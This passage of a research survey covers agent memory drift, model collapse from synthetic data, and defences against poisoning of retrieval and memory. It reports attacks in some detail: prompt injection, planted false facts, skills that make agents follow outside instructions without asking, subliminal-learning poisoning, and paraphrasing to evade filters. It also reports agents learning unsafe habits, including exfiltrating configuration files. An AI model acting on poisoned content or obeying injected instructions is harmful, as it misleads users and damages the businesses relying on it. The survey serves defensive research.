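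In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote the past experiences by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without memory. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, the results show what a skewed memory can do but provide little evidence of how often one develops.

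Changes to an agent's workflow can have a similar effect. When software optimised one agent's workflow for coding accuracy, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them, and it tended to favour the most detailed one, which could also be the most harmful.

Studies from 2026 confirm the risk but often include an attacker or search for bad outcomes. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods. Each agent did nine malicious tasks mixed with nine harmless ones, then three harmless tasks in a new session with only its skills carried over. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session and 15 caused harm there. In one example, a user had the agent save a routine that sent private configuration files to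 an outside address, and the agent retrieved it when later asked for the standard set-up.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. The remaining harm may have been concentrated in a few combinations, because two that they studied more closely caused harm in 16.0 per cent of the final tasks without any malicious exposure. Two such combinations would be enough to produce an average of 1.5 per cent across the 21 combinations, even if the others caused no harm.

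*SEABench* (2026) looks for cases in which pressure to satisfy users leads an agent to learn unsafe habits. Agents that had learned from experience failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while agents that had not learned failed none. The way the tests were chosen probably explains part of this difference. Across all the candidate tests, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the others failed 833 (24 per cent). This smaller gap is probably a better guide to the general effect.

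Learned skills can also make an agent easier to attack. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) tested three models against indirect prompt injection before and after they developed skills. The attack success rate rose from 82.2 to 97.8 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 90.0 to 100 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. It barely changed for Qwen3.8-27B, against which attacks already succeeded almost every time. Some of the skills included a rule to carry out instructions in outside content without asking the user.

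None of this establishes how often agents drift in ordinary use. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and recommends giving agents only harmless material to learn from, repeating a fixed set of safety tests, and recording both the lessons an agent keeps and those it rejects.

### Evidence that experience helps

Agents store experience because doing so often improves their performance. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents that kept records of past tasks and their outcomes beat agents without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Average success rose from 40.6 to 53.5 per cent. The test environments reported whether each task had succeeded, so the agents didn't have to judge their own work. Agents that stored general rules instead of records averaged 49.0 per cent. But one rule-based method, ExpeL, cut Llama-4-Scout's success on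 household tasks from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent.

Checking new skills also makes a large difference. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports that one system passed 71.1 per cent of a benchmark's tasks with its verifier and 41.1 per cent without it. Another system did worse on its hardest web tasks with skills it had saved without practising and verifying them than with no skills at all. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, concludes that verifying new skills before they enter the library is now a harder problem than writing them, because people can't review skills as fast as agents write them.

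Automatic checks can discard useful steps along with harmful ones. Mao and colleagues checked skills when an agent saved them and again when it retrieved them. On OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent of tasks, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent. A second version accepted a repaired skill only if it still worked on harmless examples. With this version, the agent completed 52.0 per cent of the harmless tasks, and the harm rate was 5.3 per cent.

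A check also has to measure the right thing. The customer service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation learned from high customer ratings to give refunds too freely. To catch the mistake, a shop would have to compare each refund with its written policy, regardless of the rating.

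## Retraining a model on its own output

A shop that fine-tunes its support agent on the agent's old chats is training the next version on whatever the last one said. AI developers do the same on a larger scale when they train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. Developers may generate this text on purpose or collect it from the web without knowing. If each generation of a model learns mainly from the one before, the models gradually lose accuracy and variety, and rare knowledge tends to go first. This is called model collapse.

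### Where the errors come from

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error:

- Training sets are finite. If one chat in 1,000 is about returning opened headphones, a set of 1,000 chats has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A model that learns only from that set can't learn the answer, and neither can any model that learns only from its output.
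- Models have limited capacity. A small one may merge the shop's rules for gifts, sale items and faulty goods into a single rule.
- Training is imperfect, so a model may end up with worse weights than it could have had.

Generating the text adds a further bias. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues point out in *FORTIFAI* (2025) that the usual generation settings favour the most probable words, so even a perfect model would write too little of what is rare.

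### The simplest loop

A normal distribution illustrates the effect of finite sampling alone. Suppose the real data have variance $\sigma_0^2$, and each model consists of only a mean and a variance. The first model estimates these from $n$ samples of the real data, and each later model estimates them from $n$ samples of the previous model's fitted distribution.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

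$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

The sample mean $\bar x$ lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, because it comes from those same samples. The estimate is therefore slightly too small on average, by a factor of $1-1/n$. After $t$ generations,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma_0^2.$$

With $n=100$, the expected variance after 100 generations is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent of the original. With $n=10{,}000$ it is still 99 per cent.

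A typical run loses more variance than the average across runs, because a few runs keep a large variance and pull the average up. Half of all runs have less than about 13 per cent left. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36 per cent of its starting value after 100 generations, because random gains and losses don't cancel when they multiply. For example, a rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent. Shabgahi and colleagues cite a proof that the spread goes to zero with probability 1, even when it doesn't shrink on average from one generation to the next.

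Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, conclude that forgetting is slow for simple distributions when there are many samples. This is less reassuring for rare facts, because a fact that appears five times in a huge corpus has, in effect, a sample of five.

Something similar can happen with language. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then retrained it on its own output for 12 generations. Four in five of the rarer words disappeared from the training text. A calculation that drew words at random in proportion to their earlier frequency predicted the loss to within 3 percentage points throughout, so finite sampling was enough to explain it.

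### Replacing old data or adding to it

In these loops, each generation's data replace the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping all the earlier data and adding each new synthetic batch.

Their mathematical case is linear regression. The true relation is $y=x\cdot w^*+\text{noise}$, with $d$ input features and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The first model fits $w^*$ by least squares to $T$ real examples. For each later batch, the inputs stay the same, but the previous model's predictions, plus fresh noise, take the place of the real $y$ values. Let the error be the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the true relation. An earlier result by Dohmatob and colleagues gives the error after $n$ generations when data are replaced:

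$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that when data accumulate, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Batch $i$ makes up $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the model $1/i$ as much as the first batch's did and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total squared error from this noise is at most 1.645 times the first batch's contribution, however many generations follow.

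They also considered a middle case, in which each generation discards all the old data but trains on a larger synthetic set than the last. The terms are then $1/i$, and their sum grows without limit, though slowly. With $\sigma^2=1$, $d=10$ and $T=111$, the first model's error is 0.1, and the formulas give:

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
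| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.164 |

The proof assumes that the true relation is linear, that the features are independent, normally distributed and on the same scale, that $T$ is at least $d+2$, and that every batch is the same size. These formulas describe the average over many runs. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis made public in January 2026, strengthens the results for regression and for the normal distribution by proving statements that hold almost surely for individual runs. Ott finds that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the developer retains them.

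Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on a 470-million-token collection of children's stories. Later models became worse at predicting the original stories when each model's output replaced them in the training data, but did equally well or slightly better when the output was added to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the test shows the value of keeping the first dataset even when models wrote it.

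### How realistic is the alarm?

Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open language model, then fine-tuned each later generation on the previous one's output. One version of the experiment kept none of the original data and the other kept 10 per cent. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reports that the published results cover ten generations and five random seeds. It measured three warning signs from the published graphs, and all three moved towards collapse in both versions.

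Le repeated the set-up with Wikipedia text and added fresh human text in different amounts. Without fresh text, perplexity on human text (lower is better) rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations. It levelled off at 68 with 10 per cent fresh text in each generation, at 56 with 30 per cent and at 52 with 50 per cent. Even the version without fresh text was partly protected, because every generation started again from OPT's original weights. The training text kept 59 per cent of its rarer words, whereas random sampling alone would have left 33 per cent.

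Critics think the warnings assume conditions that no developer would create. In a 2025 position paper summarised by Shabgahi and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues object that many studies train on purely synthetic data. In practice, datasets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and presumably still include the older human text. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that the same critics also argue that variance shrinks too slowly to be a practical concern.

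Shabgahi and colleagues report that a different group, Dohmatob and colleagues, found in reply that as little as 1 per cent synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models or datasets don't reliably prevent it. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) write in *SIGMA* that the effect persists however much data a developer adds, even when a constant fraction is real.

The two sides disagree partly because they measure collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it collapse when error grows without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether adding data still improves the model as much as real data would. In the regression example, accumulation holds the error at 0.163 after 100 generations. If all 100 batches were real data, 11,100 examples in total, the error would be $10/(11{,}100-11)$, or about 0.0009. Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but the 99 synthetic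 batches add nothing useful, and the error is about 180 times higher than with the same amount of real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar finding by Kazdan and colleagues that a model trained on accumulated data performs worse than one trained purely on real data.

The second yardstick is probably more useful to developers, because nobody releases a model that is visibly failing. It is much easier to miss that a model performs slightly worse than it would have if trained on real data.

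Accumulation can also fail by the first measure. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues used it with a face-generating model, the error still rose, though slowly, and the faces lost minor details such as glasses. They cite another study in which a different image model deteriorated quickly on a small dataset despite accumulation. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, note that the guarantee depends on regularity conditions, and study a pipeline where it fails. Before fitting a model, the software ranks thousands of variables and discards those that seem irrelevant. If synthetic labels reverse the ranking, more data of the same kind only reinforce the wrong order, and later training cannot recover the discarded variables.

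The timing of real data matters too. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves, for a normal distribution, that steadily reducing the share of real data in each generation's mix fails in the long run. The share of real data also falls under accumulation, but the developer then keeps the early synthetic batches, which contain fewer errors.

The experiments are difficult to compare directly. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, describes the evidence as fragmented, with different studies measuring different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted at least four phenomena that researchers call model collapse, including error that grows without limit and the amplification of a model's own quirks.

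### Fluent text, wrong facts

A model that has lost rare facts may still write well. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a three-stage decline in which factual accuracy falls while the text remains fluent, making the model "confidently wrong". In their experiments, the format of the instructions strongly affected when this happened.

This order makes sense because every sentence uses grammar, so every sample preserves it, while a particular fact may appear only once and be missed by a sample. Le measured the difference on 20,700 abstracts of language-processing papers written after OPT's original training. With 30 per cent fresh text in each generation, the loop damaged the model's predictions of rarer words more than twice as much as its predictions of common ones.

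Perplexity can miss collapse because it mostly reflects fluency, so Shabgahi and colleagues wrote a test of factual knowledge. It gives the model the start of a passage and compares the probabilities the model assigns to a true continuation and a false one. In their version of the retraining loop, the latest model rewrites the whole dataset at each stage, and the researchers then add a batch of new human text. They saw collapse reliably only when they ran six stages, by which point only about 15 per cent of the data was real.

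Le's most direct test of factual memory used 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. Some appeared hundreds of times in the training text, but half of the 2,000 appeared only about once. Le trained OPT-125m for ten generations on a mixture of the previous model's output and fresh text that gave the current facts. In one design, each generation started from OPT's original weights, and in the other, it continued from the previous generation's weights. The table shows the share of people whose city the model named correctly, averaged over the last five generations.

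| Fresh text | Original weights, facts fixed | Original weights, facts changing | Previous weights, facts fixed | Previous weights, facts changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 4% | 36% | 9% |
| 30% | 19% | 12% | 65% | 28% |
| 50% | 32% | 23% | 81% | 46% |

Training a model on some of its own output doesn't always make it worse. When the facts were fixed, models trained only on fresh text scored 55 per cent. Models that kept their earlier weights could beat this with as little as 30 per cent fresh text, because they added to what they had already learned.

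In the "changing" columns, each person had a 40 per cent chance of moving between generations. Models trained only on fresh text lost little accuracy, scoring 53 per cent. The others lost much of theirs, and many of their wrong answers had once been correct. With 30 per cent fresh text, the model that kept its weights gave an outdated city for 21 per cent of people. If the shop shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14 and retrained its agent on old chats, the agent could keep promising 30 days for the same reason.

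A related pattern occurs in post-training. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its mastery of separate mathematical skills. Several skills that were already strong, such as answering questions about money, improved. Some weak ones, including algebra, got worse, and an average score could completely hide that decline.

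### What prevents decay and what speeds it up

Fresh human text is the best-tested remedy, and Le's results suggest that it stops the decline at a level that depends on the amount used. A second remedy is to check the synthetic data. Luo and colleagues used a strong outside model to verify answers before training on them. With ordinary synthetic questions, a small Qwen model's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 71.1 to 71.5 per cent. With questions chosen to target its weaknesses and lie near the limit of its knowledge, the score reached 72.9 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for human data. All the methods used the same verifier, so the extra gain came from choosing better questions. However, Le cites work showing that a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level.

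Selecting the most typical text can make the loss of rare words much worse. Le had OPT-125m generate text and kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, the training text contained only 5 per cent of its original rarer words, against 57 per cent when Le kept a random half. Keeping the most probable text removes garbled sentences, but it also removes unusual true ones. In the simple word-prediction model, the opposite filter, which favoured rare words, saved more of them but made perplexity grow faster because it also kept the errors around them.

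This appears to conflict with *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, which argues that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its output according to its own confidence, with no outside check. Both could be right if confidence tracks correctness in the theory but mostly tracks how ordinary the text is when the model generates freely. A developer would need to find out which case applies before relying on such a filter.

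A model assigns unusually high probability to text it generated, so Shabgahi and colleagues designed a training method that ignores any token the model already assigns a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. They report that models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. For image generators, Shi and colleagues slowed the decline by choosing more varied training images. Without this selection, later models increasingly copied their training images.

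All the remedies that use human text assume that people will keep writing it. Le questions this with a theoretical model in which people either find things out for themselves, which takes effort, or ask an AI model whose next version learns from what they write. If a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it out takes 0.3 worth of effort, people switch to the AI as long as it is right more than 70 per cent of the time, and their copied answers lower its accuracy to that level. If users can check an answer with 0.05 worth of effort and correct it when it is wrong, accuracy settles near 93 per cent. Le confirmed these figures by simulating the theoretical model, but nobody has tested them on real users.

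### Finding synthetic text before training

A developer who wants to limit the share of synthetic text has to be able to recognise it. Watermarks, statistical marks that a model leaves in its own text, would help, but Shabgahi and colleagues note that few companies use them. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a whole body of text on three features: how varied its vocabulary is, how many rare phrases it contains, and how much three small language models disagree about its predictability. Synthetic text tends to have fewer rare phrases and produce less disagreement. The score is the distance between the text's features and those of a reference sample that predates widespread use of generative AI, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies.

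The score ranked collections by how contaminated they were, even when the text came from held-out model families. Setting the cut-off was harder. A simple threshold flagged clean text four times as often as intended, though more careful calibration mostly fixed this. Legal, clinical and programming text needs special care because it is repetitive even when people write it.

Contamination caused no measurable loss of accuracy at the study's small scale, so pruning had nothing to recover, and the study doesn't show that screening improves the trained model. Pruning more than the contaminated share risked doing damage. Myakala and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the score, and a human-written page with a false refund period would pass the screening.

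### Does the loop amplify a planted falsehood?

Suppose an attacker has got the 90-day refund period into a share $s_t$ of the texts about the shop's refunds. If the model repeats each version in proportion to how often it read it, and a fraction $f$ of the next training set is fresh text in which a share $h$ is false, then on average

$$s_{t+1}=f\,h+(1-f)\,s_t.$$

If 30 per cent of each generation's training text is fresh and contains no new poison, a falsehood that starts in 20 per cent of the texts falls to about 3 per cent after five generations. If the attacker keeps posting, so that 5 per cent of the fresh text is false, the falsehood's share also settles at 5 per cent, and the loop has no lasting effect on it.

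When a model is retrained only on its own output, each version of a claim keeps the same share of the text on average, but chance eventually removes one version. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the general result that a fully synthetic loop ends with a single outcome, and that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share. A falsehood in 2 per cent of the texts would have a 98 per cent chance of disappearing and a 2 per cent chance of becoming the only version the model produces.

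Selecting which outputs to retrain on would change these odds. A filter that keeps the most typical text should favor whichever version of a claim is already more common. It would therefore tend to remove a falsehood about a well-covered subject and strengthen one in a data void, where the attacker's pages may be the majority. This follows from Le's results on rare words, but Le did not test planted claims.

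The closest experiment suggests that ordinary poison does not spread easily. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found less than 0.1 per cent poison in text generated by poisoned models, even when the attacker had poisoned 40 per cent of the first model's training data. The paper's explanation is that poisoned content is largely unrelated to the subjects developers cover when they generate synthetic data. A backdoored model, for instance, is unlikely to show the planted behaviour if nobody uses the trigger. The shop is less well protected, because its customers ask about refunds every day and its chat logs would be full of the false answer. The paper also proposes an attack designed to spread through synthetic data.

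Searching the generated text for the falsehood may not be enough either. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model that preferred owls wrote data unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on that data came to prefer owls too. This happened only when both models started from the same base model, as they normally do when a company retrains its own. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) adapts the effect into an attack that works regardless of which models write the data and learn from it. The attack still worked against 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

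These experiments test one transfer of the poison, from the model that writes the data to the model that learns from it. Xie and Hu suggest studying whether the poison persists over several rounds, but we found no published experiment that tracks a planted falsehood that far.

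## Filtering, isolating, tracing and undoing poison

A shop that wants to keep a false 90-day refund period out of its agent's answers can refuse to store the claim, remove it from what the agent retrieves, limit its influence on the answer, or find it later and undo the damage. Research on document corpora has concentrated on the second and third of these. Xu and colleagues count 12 papers on defences that act mainly during retrieval, 21 on defences that act between retrieval and the finished answer, and 4 on defences that protect or repair the store itself. Most of the other defence papers they count are about protecting confidential data.

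### Controlling what gets stored

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and how it has changed. If the shop's memory software saves "refund period: 90 days" with the label "customer's letter", the agent can give the note less weight than the official policy, and staff can later find everything else that came from that letter.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends combining such records with narrow write permissions. A precise saving policy would let the support agent save a customer's contact preferences but never the shop's own rules. The software can also keep text from emails and web pages separate from the user's messages, both when the agent decides what to save and when it summarises a session. The study didn't test these measures individually. Its main evidence is that OpenClaw, which saves more cautiously, stored less poison than HERMES.

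For document corpora, Xu and colleagues list two systems of this kind. D-RAG decentralises source records and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers attaches a cryptographic record that links an answer to its evidence.

Provenance shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true, so it offers little protection when an attacker breaks into a supplier's data feed or when the poison arrives as the user's own message, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found. A person who approves each new entry might catch some of these cases, but would soon stop reading carefully if the agent saved dozens of notes a day. It is probably more practical to require approval only for entries that could change payments, permissions or policies.

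### Why injection detectors miss false facts

A system can also scan incoming text with a detector built for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on attacks from MPBench. The table separates attacks with visible signs, such as commands or heavy repetition, from those that look like ordinary facts, past cases or procedures.

| Detector | All attacks caught | With visible signs | Ordinary-looking | False alarms |
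|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 43% | 1% |

PromptArmor, the best of the four, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its guard. It still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks, because these detectors look for instructions to the agent. A sentence like "The refund period is now 90 days" contains none, and the detector can't tell whether it is poison because it doesn't have the shop's real policy.

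Training the detectors on memory poisoning barely helped. PIGuard's detection rate for ordinary-looking attacks rose from 18 to 47 per cent, but its rate for the other attacks fell slightly and its false alarms rose from 0.3 to 5.3 per cent. An adapted PromptArmor did a little worse than the original.

Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can be a burden when poison is rare. If 10 of every 10,000 texts are poisoned, PromptArmor would catch about 7 of them and flag about 100 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 16 would be genuine. The 1 per cent figure is also uncertain, because the published percentages appear to come from only about 300 attacks and 300 harmless texts.

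Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found an even wider gap with poisoned emails and calendar invitations. PromptArmor, running on a GPT model, caught 85 per cent of those that contained direct orders but only 6 per cent of those that contained false facts or polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

### Scoring a memory before saving it

Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, that checks the source and likely effect of each proposed memory. They tested it on five memory systems in an office assistant, with four models and 16 attack scenarios. Without a defence, the assistants stored about 98 per cent of the poison, and it changed their behaviour about 60 per cent of the time on average.

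AM-Sentry's saving policy comes in three levels of strictness. The most lenient only asks a model whether the entry will be useful. In the middle version, the model gives four scores between 0 and 1: future usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, the riskiness of that type of entry $t$, and how well it can identify the origin $o$. The software then calculates

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o),$$

and saves the entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

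These formulas can let false facts through. The policy scores an instruction as $t=1$ and a fact as $t=0$. If the judge classifies the 90-day claim as a fact, $V$ is zero whoever sent it. If the judge also rates the claim as essential but completely unreliable, $U$ is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$, and the software saves it. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge, this version admitted 70 to 84 per cent of the poisoned entries.

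The strictest version scores each entry on seven items, including whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. It rejects outright any entry that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully. A second model then checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first model. On average, this version admitted 15 per cent of the poison with three of the models, but 77 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble following the format.

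A separate screen checks memories again at retrieval and drops those that are irrelevant, contain instructions from an untrusted source, make outside claims it can't verify, or contradict trusted information. Together with the strictest saving policy, this screen kept the attack's overall success rate below 12 per cent on three models and at 20 per cent on Llama.

With the memory system A-Mem and most models, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen lowered the F1 score, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 1, by only 0.01 to 0.04. Llama's score fell further because the model also rejected many harmless memories, and the ExpeL memory system tended to do worse as the policy became stricter. The usefulness test covered one simulated working week with 32 events, so it provides little evidence of how much usefulness an assistant would lose over a year.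 Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could try to make an instruction look like a fact.

### Filtering retrieved passages

Software can still remove a poisoned passage after it is retrieved and before it reaches the model. One early idea was to discard passages with high perplexity. This can catch passages that open with scrambled words, but it fails when a language model writes the false claim, because the text is often more fluent than genuine web pages.

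Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three other checks:

- **Clustering** converts the retrieved passages into embeddings with a second model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
- **A text filter** discards a passage if its first 20 tokens repeat too much of the question, as PoisonedRAG's passages do.
- **A model check** has a language model answer the question from memory, then drops passages that strongly contradict its answer. The default version runs this only when the other two checks disagree.

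The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions per dataset and retrieved 50. The attack success rate fell from 67 to 3 per cent on NQ, from 87 to 14 per cent on HotpotQA and from 64 to 4 per cent on MS-MARCO. Accuracy under attack came within 2 points of normal on NQ and 6 on MS-MARCO, but stayed 16 points below normal on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

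Most of the protection came from the text filter. By itself, it cut the attack success rate on NQ to 4 per cent, while clustering alone left it at 33 per cent. An attacker can therefore remove most of the protection by paraphrasing the question instead of copying it. Using a different embedding model for the clustering was central to the design but made no significant difference.

The model check helps against paraphrasing only if the model already knows the answer. When the researchers tried ten questions about events after the model's training, the check reached no verdict on any of them and, as designed, kept the passages. The other two checks still removed all 30 planted passages in that small test. The model check would also reach no verdict on the shop's private refund policy and would keep the false passage, although the other two checks might still remove it.

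### Voting with isolated passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which changes how the model reads retrieved passages instead of trying to identify the false ones. It splits the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A poisoned passage, however persuasive, can then affect only its own group's answer.

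Suppose the shop's software retrieves 10 passages and treats each as its own group. Seven passages produce the answer 30 days, two produce 90 days, perhaps because they come from old Christmas pages, and one produces no answer. An attacker does the most damage by replacing passages that support the leading answer, since each replacement takes a vote from 30 days and adds one to 90 days.

| Passages replaced | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 90 days | Winner |
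|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 30 days |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 30 days |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 30 days |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 90 days |

If the leading answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the result is safe against $m$ replaced passages whenever

$$a-b>2m.$$

Here the lead is 5, so two replacements cannot change the winner, but three can. The guarantee against two replacements is a certificate because it holds for any text the attacker might write, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It doesn't certify that the answer is true. If seven of the genuine passages were out of date, the same guarantee would apply to the outdated answer.

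Real answers are harder to count because they can express nearly the same thing in different words, such as "30 days" and "about a month". RobustRAG therefore needs other methods for combining free text. One method looks for keywords that enough of the separate answers share.

Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the method provably gives a correct answer under a stated amount of corruption. Xu and colleagues report 69 to 71 per cent for RobustRAG on a set of multiple-choice questions, but only 31 to 38 per cent on the version that required written answers.

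Isolation also prevents the model from combining facts from different groups. A customer who wants to return opened headphones bought in a sale may need one passage about opened goods and another about sale items. If the passages are in separate groups, neither group can answer the question, and the model may abstain or guess for both. The method is also slow because it needs a model call for each group. In Bin Munir and colleagues' tests, it used 31 to 36 calls per question.

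### Looking for the outlier

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, also rely on an honest majority but remove suspected poison before the model answers, so the model can still read the remaining passages together. Their software uses a second model, called an encoder, whose internal state is a long list of numbers. Let $h_0$ be that state after the encoder reads the question alone, and $h_i$ the state after it reads the question with passage $i$. The shift that the passage causes is $\delta_i=h_i-h_0$. Subtracting the average shift removes what all $k$ passages have in common, mainly the topic:

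$$z_i=\delta_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\delta_j.$$

(The full method also discards unresponsive dimensions and limits unusually large shifts.) Passages that make similar claims should then have similar $z_i$, while a passage with a false claim should have a $z_i$ far from the others. The software takes the centre of the group to be the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the $z_i$, because a few distant points affect it much less than they affect an average. It scores each passage by its distance from the centre and from its nearest neighbours, and keeps no more than half of the passages.

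Quan and colleagues compared this with earlier defences. For each question, they retrieved 10 passages, one of them planted using the PoisonedRAG attack. InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support its answer, and TrustRAG scores how far the system should trust each passage. The table shows the published results averaged over three datasets and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

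| Defence | Correct with no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 43% |
| InstructRAG | 78% | 38% |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 16% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 16% |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 6% |

RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks, but the accuracy it lost varied widely between tests. It lost none on MS-MARCO with Mistral-7B and 15 points on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. Discarding half of the passages probably hurts accuracy most when an answer needs several of them. RAGSentinel took about one second per question, roughly twice as long as the undefended system and a third as long as RobustRAG.

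Quan and colleagues prove that their method keeps only clean passages if fewer than half are poisoned, the clean ones lie close together, and every poisoned one lies far enough from them. This guarantee is weaker in practice than RobustRAG's because the shop would have to know which passages were poisoned to check that the conditions hold for a real question. RobustRAG's guarantee requires only a limit on how many passages the attacker can replace.

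### When poison fills most of the results

When nearly all the retrieved passages are planted, as in PoisonedRAG's main tests, a vote among them selects the attacker's answer, and an outlier filter may discard the only genuine passage. RAGSentinel kept the attack's success rate below 14 per cent when up to two in ten passages were poisoned, but with four or more, the system gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer more often than the correct one.

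TRIS also failed when it retrieved only five passages, with attack success rates of 85 to 93 per cent, compared with 3 or 4 per cent for 10 or more passages. Bin Munir and colleagues blame unreliable clustering of so few passages. TRIS's fallback may also have contributed, because it returns to the unfiltered set if the filters reject every passage, and that set could consist entirely of poison. The text filter doesn't depend on a majority, so it can remove five copied questions even when they make up half of the results.

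Retrieving more passages is therefore an easy improvement if the corpus contains enough good ones, but it doesn't help in a data void. Majority methods also have trouble with genuine changes. If the shop shortens its refund period today, the one updated page will be the outlier until staff correct the rest.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to get past a particular defence. Xu and colleagues found that few defence papers test against one, and that the main exceptions are RobustRAG and a method called RAGShield. *RAGSentinel* and *TRIS* also test against adaptive attacks, although the attacker has incomplete knowledge in both.

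| | RAGSentinel | TRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Planted / retrieved passages | 1 / 10 | 5 / 50 |
| Success of the ordinary attack, NQ | 3–6% | 3% |
| Success of the ordinary attack, HotpotQA | 6–11% | 14% |
| What the adaptive attacker changes | Selects passages that evade one part of the filter | Paraphrases the copied question |
| Success of the adaptive attack | Up to 11% in the reported HotpotQA example | 32% on NQ, or 15% with the model check always on |
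| What the attacker can't use | The encoder | The clustering model and exact thresholds |

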